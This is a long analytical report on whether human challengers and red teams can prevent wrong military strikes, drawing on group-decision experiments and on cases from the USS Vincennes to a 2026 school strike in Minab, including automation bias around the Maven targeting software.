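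When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of ways to support the view they already held. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) varied whether people knew what the devil's advocate really believed, and measured the number and quality of the solutions they proposed. Authentic dissent again worked better. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

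Experienced people showed a similar difference. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others contained a real minority, and some used devil's advocacy while others did not. The researchers measured how much each group favoured information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that devil's advocacy still had some effect.

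These experiments suggest that a strike cell would discount a challenger who has to object every time. They measured thoughts, solutions and searches for information, so they don't show that authentic dissenters would prevent more wrong strikes.

But a challenger who records a judgement before hearing the cell's view, as proposed earlier, doesn't have to pretend to disagree. If that judgement is "probably a crane lorry", the later objection is sincere. A challenger who also sees a launcher can say so and still ask who uses the warehouse. The force would then be assigning someone to look independently rather than to disagree. However, if a decoy fools the challenger too, nobody argues the other side. None of these experiments tested this arrangement.

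### What the premortem changes

Most research on the premortem, in which a group imagines that its plan has failed and explains why, measures confidence. Collins's *The premortem* describes an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons, did. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

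Klein was testing his own method, so later tests are useful. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a plan for handling a possible email security breach, but Veinott had also worked on the first experiment. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, presents more independent evidence from 2,345 people who predicted basketball or American football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem also reduced their overconfidence. But people who imagined failing tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. A strike cell might similarly blame the imagined disaster on faulty intelligence, when it would be more useful to identify its own failure to check who uses the building.

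Identifying reasons a plan might fail doesn't guarantee a better plan. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that listed an average of 17.8 reasons their video game might fail. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, but few teams simplified their designs.

The premortem looks better in an experiment Collins also describes, with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel judged their answers without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and were better at identifying serious problems that the real project had missed. In another experiment, with 52 Army cadets, teams committed fewer fouls in timed field exercises when they used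 a premortem. Both results concern planning, and neither shows that a premortem helps people recognise what is in an image.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) therefore proposes judging such methods by calibration, meaning that people who say they are 80 percent sure should be right about 80 percent of the time. Calibration is a sensible minimum, but a strike cell also needs to know which targets are more likely to be wrong. A cell that is 95 percent sure of each of its 100 targets and right about 95 of them is perfectly calibrated and still strikes five wrong targets. A premortem would help if it made the cell less confident about those five in particular, but the confidence experiments don't show whether it does.

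### Structured analysis

In the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts consider several explanations at once. They draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. They choose the explanation with the least evidence against it.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half received half a day's training in ACH. All 50 then had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. According to probability theory, he most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 percent.

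| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered which evidence was most informative | 80% | 32% |
| Tested how their conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |

Analysts trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) considered more of the evidence but were hardly more likely to choose the right tribe. Random guessing would have scored 25 percent. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a large effect in either direction. Only one in five trained analysts followed ACH's rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation, so the experiment tested the method as analysts actually use it.

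They probably did worse partly because they neglected population shares. On the evidence alone, the man looked about as likely to belong to the Acanda tribe as to the Conda, but the Acanda made up only 5 percent of the population and the Conda 30 percent. The same mistake is easy to make in targeting. Suppose a launcher is ten times as likely as a crane lorry to produce a given image, but the district has 20 such lorries for every launcher. The vehicle is still twice as likely to be a lorry as a launcher. A challenger's list of questions should therefore include "How common are harmless lookalikes in this area?"

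Other tests of ACH give little reason for optimism. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) analysed the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment and found that the trained group was less consistent and marginally less accurate. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 study by Whitesmith in which ACH did not reduce confirmation bias. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) say that working through a table one item at a time discourages analysts from noticing that some items depend on others. Analysts who review a target file this way could miss that some reports merely repeat each other.

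Simpler methods may work better against confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues' 2019 review describes a 1984 experiment in which people gave more weight to conflicting evidence after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. It also describes a training game with personal feedback that reduced bias for at least two months. A challenger could apply the first method by asking one question: "If this message had said 'delivering furniture', what would we think those boxes were?"

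### From students to strike crews

The failure to pool information probably carries over to trained crews, because researchers have found it repeatedly and the accounts of Kabul describe something similar. A method that helps beginners may do less for trained crews. Dhami and colleagues' 2019 paper describes a test with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of analysis, partly because the experienced people were already less biased. The West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, which also suggests that studies of students may overstate the problem. Crews may also refuse to use a method. In another study, Army intelligence officers resisted ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

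Rank and responsibility could make crews more biased than students. Frey and Schulz-Hardt found that groups searched for information in a more one-sided way when they had a directive leader or had to justify a decision that might prove objectively wrong. Both conditions are normal in a strike cell, so a challenger there could have more bias to correct but also more difficulty getting the cell to listen.

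Most of these experiments also lasted a single session. A crew would hear the same challenger every shift and might learn to trust that person or might stop listening, as analysts reportedly did with Aman's devil's advocates. The laboratory results are good reasons to test a challenger, but they can't predict how many wrong strikes one would prevent.

### An experiment that would settle the question

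A proper test would use real targeting teams and many cases with known answers. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, explains that when a general expects to win a battle and loses, it is hard to know whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. The usual solution is to score many judgements together.

Most of the cases should come from exercises on a training range, where the organisers know which vehicles are launchers and which are crane lorries. Recordings of past strikes would add realism, but investigators are more likely to have established the truth about strikes that drew complaints. Each team would work through different cases under four conditions, in random order:

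1. The cell works as usual.
2. The cell gets an extra analyst with no special role.
3. The extra analyst has to argue against every target.
4. The extra analyst judges the images alone first, then objects only if he or she disagrees with the cell.

The extra analyst in condition 2 matters because an additional reviewer may help whatever their title. Comparing assigned objections with sincere ones would test whether Nemeth's finding holds for trained crews. All conditions would have the same time limits, and some vehicles would drive away during the recording, so crews that delayed could lose a valid target.

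The researchers would record what information each cell asked for and how confident it was. The main results would be the share of wrong targets the cell stopped, the share of valid targets it stopped, and the share of valid targets that escaped. Comparing these with the results when the cell works as usual would give measured values for h, f and d.

The share of wrong targets in the test is a compromise between realism and length. Suppose cells normally strike half of the wrong targets they see, and a challenger would cut this to 30 percent. The researchers would need about 93 wrong targets in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If one case in five is wrong, that means 465 cases per condition, or 1,860 across four conditions. Twenty cells could handle 93 cases each, which would take each cell about 23 hours at 15 minutes a case. The test would actually need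 somewhat more cases, because decisions by the same cell tend to resemble each other. If only one case in 20 were wrong, the test would be more realistic but four times as long. If half were wrong, it would be much shorter, but the cells would soon learn to distrust every target.

If the challenger made cells stop 40 percent more of the wrong targets and 40 percent more of the valid ones, the cells would only have become more cautious. If it made them stop 40 percent more of the wrong targets but 5 percent more of the valid ones, a commander could weigh the wrong strikes prevented against the valid strikes lost for each type of target. If an ordinary extra analyst did just as well, the force could hire more analysts instead of using challengers.

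## Does challenge survive time pressure and stress?

The student groups that chose an airline pilot talked for 15 to 26 minutes on average, and nobody was in danger if they were slow. A strike cell may have two minutes and believe that lives depend on deciding even faster. Under that pressure, a challenge can fail because the person with contrary evidence never mentions it, or because the others hear it and don't act on it.

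### What a deadline does to a group

Much of the research starts from the attentional focus model, which Karau and Kelly proposed in 1992. It predicts that groups under time pressure attend to the few cues that seem most relevant and treat finishing as their main goal. A little pressure can help by making the group ignore distractions, but under more pressure it begins to miss information it needs. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of research on groups and teams, finds that time pressure generally worsens performance because it limits people's capacity to think.

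Hurried groups may miss facts because members leave them out of the discussion rather than because they never took them in. An experiment that imposed the deadline before people read the facts supports this explanation. Hurried members remembered as much as unhurried ones, but once they started talking they left out whatever they judged less important. If strike cells behave the same way, a challenger could recover some missing facts in seconds by asking what people have seen but not mentioned.

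Time pressure does the most harm when people already agree. In *Group interaction and group decision-making*, a Purdue University dissertation, groups had to pool what they knew to choose the best drug, much as in the pilot experiment. Each member's own information favoured a worse drug, either mildly or strongly. Time pressure led to poorer decisions only when that information strongly favoured the worse drug. This is a concern for a cell in which everyone started from the same yellow box. But groups shared more of their private information, and decided better, when the researchers labelled the facts that only one member had. Software could label a drone crew's observation in the same way.

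Stress also makes people focus on their own task and lose sight of the team. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, found that the effect of stress on team performance became much weaker once they controlled for this shift in focus. Kearney (2022), in *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure*, cites the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's argument that time pressure makes groups demand conformity and reject minority views.

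*Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) found that stress made both leaders and members more receptive to information from others. The competing prediction was that stress would concentrate decisions at the top. Greater receptiveness should help a challenger, but it will also lead people to accept more of their colleagues' mistakes.

### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

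The best-documented case of a correct warning under extreme time pressure comes from the *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) combines the ship's recorded data with the crew's testimony. The ship had been exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats for four minutes when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The table gives the recorded positions, with distances in nautical miles.

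| Time (GMT) | Distance and altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Radar detects the airliner. The crew labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders require. |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The crew checks the schedule of commercial flights. |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Radio warnings begin. The airliner never answers. |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator sees a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and reports a possible F-14. One of the ship's two guns jams. |
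| 06:51 | About 28 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the "F-14" turns away. An officer says "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire. |
| 06:53 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet | A petty officer begins to report that the aircraft is descending. |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Five seconds into the minute, Rogers turns the firing key. |

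The missiles hit 38 seconds later, killing all 290 people on board.

The officer who thought the aircraft might be an airliner had noticed that it was climbing slowly. He jumped up and warned both Rogers and the captain's main adviser on air threats, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers then had two to three minutes before he turned the key, but nobody seems to have asked the officer for his reasons or told anyone to check. The officer's reported words also gave only his conclusion and left out the slow climb that supported it.

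Rogers was occupied with the gunboats. The ship, moving at 30 knots, turned so sharply to aim its working gun that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. The large displays in front of Rogers could not show live altitude. The crew's check of the flight schedule had also seemed to rule out an airliner. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes that mistake to the darkness of the room, a time-zone change and the flight's late departure.

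Because the aircraft was labeled "assumed enemy", anyone who thought it was harmless had to prove it, and "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) was not enough proof. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that, even without the F-14 report, Rogers would have had to treat a possibly hostile aircraft the same way. The F-14 report was probably based on a signal from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his transponder reader aimed at the airport as the airliner flew away from it.

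Some of the crew then wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending. The adviser passed their reports to Rogers without looking at the readout on his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He had worked with the men who made the reports and said, "I had no reason to doubt them." Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, though perhaps not independently. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. As Driskell and Salas would predict, the crew was receptive to information under stress, including these mistaken reports.

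*The Vicennes incident*, from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines another explanation, that the crew confused the airliner's track number with another aircraft's. The airliner was briefly track 4474 before it became 4131, and the old number was soon in use for an aircraft about 100 miles away. The official investigators ruled out a mix-up in the data link between ships, but an operator could still have asked for the wrong number. Since a correct answer about the wrong aircraft would be worse than no answer, a challenger should identify the aircraft by its position, as in "the aircraft 20 miles north-east of us".

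A better challenge might have saved the airliner, but the officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. The chairman thought it unlikely that the altitude alone would have settled the decision, since even a climbing aircraft at that distance could attack. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems more persuasive, because Rogers did respond to missing evidence when he knew about it. He had already held fire at 20 miles when the ship detected no electronic signals from an attacker. Saying "Is it climbing? Read me the altitude" would have taken about five seconds and produced a fact that anyone could check.

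The crew of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, understood the situation better. Two of them identified the aircraft as a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca and recalled telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. The captain, David Carlson, also judged that the aircraft was no threat, then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. The US Department of Defense's published timeline includes no message passing this judgement to the *Vincennes*, and nobody had the job of passing it on.

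Stress may not fully explain the shootdown. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, Carlson saw it as the climax of Rogers's aggressiveness, which Carlson had first noticed a month earlier. The ship had also entered Iranian waters while fighting the gunboats. If Carlson was right, Rogers created some of the time pressure himself, and challenging him before the gun battle might have helped more than challenging him during it.

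### Training people to doubt quickly

Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, developed a short method for naval officers who must decide whether to engage a contact whose intentions are unclear. They based it partly on interviews about nine real encounters of this kind.

The officer first decides whether there is time to think. He or she should probably act at once unless the risk of waiting is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or doesn't quite fit a familiar pattern. Experienced officers often found more time than beginners, who treated the maximum range of the enemy's weapons as their deadline. Experienced officers asked at what range this enemy had actually fired in the past, and what it would have to do before firing. They also prepared their response in advance so that they could wait longer.

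If there is time, the officer follows four steps:

1. **Story:** assume the current judgement is right, and work out what should have happened already and what should happen next.
2. **Test:** compare that story with what the crew has observed, and try to explain anything that conflicts with it.
3. **Evaluate:** consider how far-fetched the explanations are, and build a rival story if they are too strained.
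4. **Plan:** prepare for the possibility that the preferred story is wrong.

In one encounter, an aircraft approached an American cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and not answering electronic identification requests. Only its slow speed suggested that it was not attacking. An officer on the cruiser tried to work out why an attacker would fly so slowly. The pilot might be searching by eye, but he was flying straight. He might already know where the ship was, but he was not heading directly for it. He might be searching by radar, but his radar was off. He might be planning to shoot blind, but that seemed implausible. The officer held fire and warned the aircraft with the ship's targeting radar, and it immediately identified itself as friendly.

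The training also includes a form of devil's advocacy that an officer can do alone. The officer imagines that an infallible crystal ball has shown the judgement to be wrong, and has to explain the evidence some other way. The officer then imagines that this explanation is wrong too, and has to find another. For the supposed rocket launcher beside the warehouse, the first explanation might be that it's a crane and the second that it's a decoy. Each exercise takes a few minutes. After about half an hour of practice, trainees began to think of exceptions without the crystal ball.

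The same technique also helps people explain away evidence against a belief they already hold. Someone convinced that the airliner was an F-14 could have invented a reason for an attacking F-14 to climb. An officer should therefore apply the technique to both the hostile and the harmless explanation, and compare how much must be assumed for each.

On the *Vincennes*, the time to do this was 06:51. A mistake would have been terrible, the evidence was mixed, and the aircraft was still almost three minutes from the ten-mile point at which Rogers thought he would have to act. When the first report of a descent came, he had only 20 to 30 seconds left.

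Cohen and colleagues tested the training twice. At the Surface Warfare Officers School, 40 officers received 90 minutes of it, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed difficulties in their own jobs. At the Naval Postgraduate School, 35 officers from several services trained in two sessions of two hours each, with no comparison group. Before and after the training, officers played through simulated encounters and answered written questions. The measures included how much conflicting evidence each officer identified and how many alternative explanations each proposed. All the critical thinking skills improved significantly in the second test. They also improved in the first, but some of those gains could have been due to chance.

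These results show that busy officers can learn the method in a few hours, but they are much weaker evidence that officers would use it in combat. The researchers paused the simulation three times to ask officers directly for conflicting evidence and alternatives. Officers worked alone and could not fire. The researchers had also reduced the number of aircraft and ships in the practice scenarios to give officers more time to think. In the second test, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

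A later Army test addresses the fear that such training makes people hesitate. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, reports that the training did not lower officers' confidence in their evaluations or make them oversensitive to new information. The premortem, by contrast, reliably lowered confidence. The Army result doesn't show that officers would make the right decision more often, and none of these tests was a field trial of red teaming in AI-assisted strikes.

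### Short rules from aviation and medicine

Pilots and surgical teams also have to challenge each other quickly, and some of their rules would fit a strike cell. Under the two-challenge rule, which medicine borrowed from aviation, a team member who gets no adequate answer repeats the concern. If the second attempt also fails, they take a stronger step agreed on beforehand, such as taking the controls or calling a more senior doctor. Many airlines let either pilot call off a landing, and the other must comply before discussing it.

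Under the two-challenge rule, a raised hand would not count as an adequate answer, so the officer on the *Vincennes* would have had to speak again: "Possible airliner. It's climbing. Confirm altitude." A strike cell could adopt the same format of one doubt, one piece of evidence and one request. The cell's agreed stronger step might be a short hold or a direct call to the approver.

The best-known measurements come from the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which makes the team pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the body part, and raise any concerns. When eight hospitals in different countries introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and complications from 11 to 7 percent. But when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists, deaths fell only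 from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, which could have been chance, and complications hardly changed.

The first result compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, so other improvements may have contributed. The checklist also covers items unrelated to challenge, such as antibiotics. The contrast is still a useful warning for a strike cell, because staff can recite "What else could it be?" on every shift without looking for an answer.

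### How to spend a reviewer's day

Even a quick challenge takes staff time. Two people on 12-hour shifts can staff one desk for 1,440 minutes a day, if neither takes a break. At the reported Maven rate of 1,000 candidates a day, that allows 86 seconds per candidate. At 5,000 a day, it allows 17 seconds. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the desk can complete 144 a day, which is 14 percent of 1,000 candidates or 3 percent of 5,000.

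The reviewers could check every candidate briefly, check a random sample, or start with the candidates that software has flagged. A comparison of these options, using invented numbers throughout, might assume that 5 percent of candidates are wrong and that the software flags 40 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the valid ones. It might also assume that a ten-minute review of a wrong candidate has a 40 percent chance of catching the error, and that a shorter review has a proportionally lower chance.

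| How the desk spends its 1,440 minutes | Errors caught among 1,000 candidates (50 wrong) | Errors caught among 5,000 candidates (250 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, for 86 or 17 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| A random 144, for ten minutes each | 3 | 3 |
| Flagged candidates first, for ten minutes each | 9 | 17 |

Brief checks and random sampling tie only under the assumption that catches rise in proportion to time. If an expert can recognise many crane lorries at a glance, brief checks are better. If the desk caught 20 percent of errors in 86 seconds, it would find 10 of the 50, slightly more than by starting with the flags. But if the mistake appears only after someone looks up who uses the building, a 17-second check will catch almost nothing. A force could use the planted-error test proposed earlier to measure how many errors its reviewers catch at each speed.

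Reviewing flagged candidates first does best in the table, but at 5,000 candidates a day it still misses 233 of the 250 errors. More staff would help, but giving every candidate a ten-minute review would take 70 people working 12-hour shifts every day. The system's appeal is that a cell of about 20 can run it.

A better solution is for the red team to review only the candidates that commanders have chosen for a possible strike. US forces hit about 600 targets a day in the first ten days of the war with Iran. Nine people could have spent ten minutes on each if the targets had reached them evenly through the day, and their salaries would have been trivial compared with the cost of the air campaign.

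With fewer staff, the reviewers should start where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed strikes are on occupied buildings, where a mistake would kill ten people, and the rest are on vehicles, where it would kill two. With the same error and catch rates as before, reviewing all the building strikes and then 44 vehicle strikes would prevent about 22 deaths, compared with about 8 from reviewing 144 strikes chosen at random.

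However, the label used to sort targets by risk may be wrong. A school that the target file describes as an empty barracks would go to the bottom of the list, so the desk should keep perhaps a tenth of its time for random checks, as with unflagged targets.

Proposals also arrive unevenly. If 200 come in during one hour of heavy fighting, the desk can fully review only six of them in that hour. Reviewers should work through fixed and on-call targets during quiet hours, so that they can spend the busy ones on vehicles that have just appeared.

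## When do commanders act on a challenge?

A quick challenge is useful only if the person who can stop the strike hears it and acts on it. American forces hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a convoy of Afghan civilians in Uruzgan in 2010 and a primary school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Somebody on the American side had noticed a problem before each strike, but the warning failed at a different point each time. Those failures suggest what a challenger would need.

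### Belgrade and Uruzgan

On 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the building in the belief that it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, which was actually about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. An officer had worked out the agency's position from its street address and the house numbers on parallel streets. The databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. (China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.)

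One intelligence officer questioned the target. The officer didn't know it was an embassy, but thought the procurement agency was in another building nearby. According to the official American account, the officer raised this informally with colleagues, including staff at the task force in Naples, days before the bombing. On 7 May the officer learned that the building was on that night's list and called again, but the bomber was already on its way.

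The doubt was specific, and someone who knew the city could probably have settled it quickly. But an informal call didn't oblige anyone to check, or to keep the building off the target list until they had. Waiting would have done little harm, because an office building can't move. In April 2000 Tenet dismissed one officer, reprimanded six others and praised the one who had spoken up.

In Uruzgan, in southern Afghanistan, the people who received the warning didn't want to believe it. On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone followed three vehicles for more than three hours. The commander of an American special forces team on the ground some miles away thought the vehicles carried Taliban fighters preparing to attack. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the drone's video and typed what they saw to its crew in Nevada, who then described the scene to the team by radio.

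The screeners reported at least one child. According to a transcript the Pentagon later released, the camera operator answered, "I don't think they have kids out at this hour." The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children and slow to report rifles. The screeners later changed "child" to "adolescent", and the ground commander came to believe the vehicles were full of fighting-age men. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles. The Americans counted 15 or 16 dead, while Afghan elders counted 23, including two small boys. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the attack, blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" and also criticised the command posts that should have been supervising the operation.

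A direct line from the screeners to the ground commander would have bypassed the crew's disbelief, but it might not have been enough, because the screeners had softened their own report. Recording their first description and sending it to the commander unchanged would have dealt with both problems.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the school during lessons. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat later authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg article based on unnamed officials, is the fullest account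 of the Pentagon's internal investigation. It says that two Tomahawks struck the building and its grounds, and that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

The school had once been part of the military compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The American target record still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Central Command officers created the strike coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service.

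At least one analyst had noticed the change and, by 2019, had recorded it in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people building the strike list could therefore consult the official record without seeing the note. The note was the most useful doubt in any of the three cases because it contained the fact that would have saved the school, but it was about seven years old and had never reached a decision-maker.

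A second warning reportedly did reach decision-makers. CNN reported in July, according to Straight Arrow News, that the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Three unnamed sources said senior commanders approved some of the strikes based on those records anyway. Two of them said commanders did so for "expediency", as the military hurried to build its target lists, and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. A White House official told CNN only that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

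We don't know how many records carried the warning. If ten out of 1,000 did, commanders ignored a rare warning. If 600 did, they may have seen it as the normal state of the database, which would be alert fatigue. The warning also indicated only that the record was old, while the analyst's note described what had changed. Each would have been much more persuasive if commanders had seen them together.

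The Americans were under real time pressure, but they had partly created it themselves. The Los Angeles Times says the administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the list-building that had previously taken hours. Yet the school was very well suited to a hold, because it was a fixed building on a planned list and nobody has said that it had to be hit on the first day.

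Estimates of the dead differ:

| Source of the count | Dead |
|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, early March | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | At least 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156, including 120 pupils |
| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150, including at least 123 children |

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran used the prosecutor's count in its September report, according to *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*, a Vietnamese news report by Báo Gia Lai. Amnesty International gives the same numbers. This is probably the most reliable Iranian count, because officials had had almost six weeks to identify the dead and had no obvious reason to lower an earlier figure. Some of the 123 children may not have been pupils.

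### Whether AI played a part

In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had any role. Just Security reports that officials familiar with the preliminary inquiry thought AI was an unlikely cause, and Albergotti's unnamed sources blamed the people who compiled the list. In June, Amnesty International USA complained that there was still no information on the question. It noted that the head of Anthropic, whose language model the US military has used, had said he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran.

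In September, officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. The officials couldn't say why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

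Both sides may be right, because they are answering different questions. No public evidence suggests that an AI model misidentified a school as a naval base. The wrong label was already in the record when Maven received it. But if reviewers checked less because they thought the software was checking, its presence still contributed to the deaths. The West Point experiment could not measure this form of automation bias.

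CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are also hard to reconcile. If the systems had marked the record as outdated, it is odd that people were waiting for Maven to do so. Perhaps the warning stayed in the source database and never appeared on Maven's screens, or perhaps the commanders who saw it were not the staff who trusted Maven. Nobody has published enough to tell. The difference matters because a better display would solve the first problem but would not stop a commander who reads the warning and proceeds anyway.

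Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that might disqualify it, according to a person familiar with the work. The function closely resembles a machine challenger that checks for stale and conflicting data. The same person says the function has caught some anomalies, but doesn't say how many or how often it raises false alarms.

### The official inquiry

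The Pentagon opened a formal fact-finding investigation in March under Army Regulation 15-6. Lawfare reports that a general from outside the chain of command of those involved is leading it. An unnamed official told NPR that the aim was to establish how the mistake happened.

By early July, military leaders had not ordered the usual intelligence review of the strike on a school in Iran, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. Analysts had answered the basic questions within a week, such as whether the missiles hit their intended target. The review is the next step, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the available intelligence to establish what happened. Officials also told CNN that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a few officers, although commanders still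 launching strikes on Iran could have learned from the interviews.

CNN's sources gave two explanations for the missing review. One source said the review could not run alongside an independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The first explanation is ordinary. If the second is true, the punishment for the 2025 assessment helped to prevent a review that might also have been unwelcome.

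The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the work then continued because the mistakes went back years. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

In a report published that month, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*. The mission said the failure to update the information and confirm the target went beyond negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted "recklessly as regards the possibility that this would happen". The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. If accurate, CNN's account of ignored warnings would support the finding of recklessness.

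In October, Hegseth's advisers told some staff that the American report would not appear until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon still described the investigation as unfinished.

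### What became of the American red teams

The plan that the Pentagon adopted after the Kabul strike called for red teams at its main commands. The best public evidence that they were used in real operations is one line in the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). According to that line, Central Command brought red team analysts, and specialists in the civilian surroundings of targets, into the targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, the campaign of strikes on the Houthis in Yemen that began in 2024. The report does not say how many targets they questioned or whether any commander changed a decision.

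The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) evaluated the whole plan between October 2024 and September 2025 and published its findings in May 2026. It judged the objective on misidentified targets and cognitive bias "partially complete" because commands had run red team training and issued some policies by February 2025, but it later changed this to "at risk". It did not give a separate verdict on the requirement for red teaming policies or report how many of the planned red team posts were filled. Fourteen parts of the department had struggled to hire and train staff for the wider programme, and the job classifications that would have made red teamers easier to recruit were still unfinished.

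The Joint Staff told the inspector general that the Army gave up its revived red team course because the course fell below the threshold for funding. The Joint Staff was exploring a replacement with a red teaming centre at the University at Albany. Joint Special Operations Command wrote its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment. This training may last longer than a school because units have to rehearse anyway, but it teaches the cell to question itself without adding an outsider.

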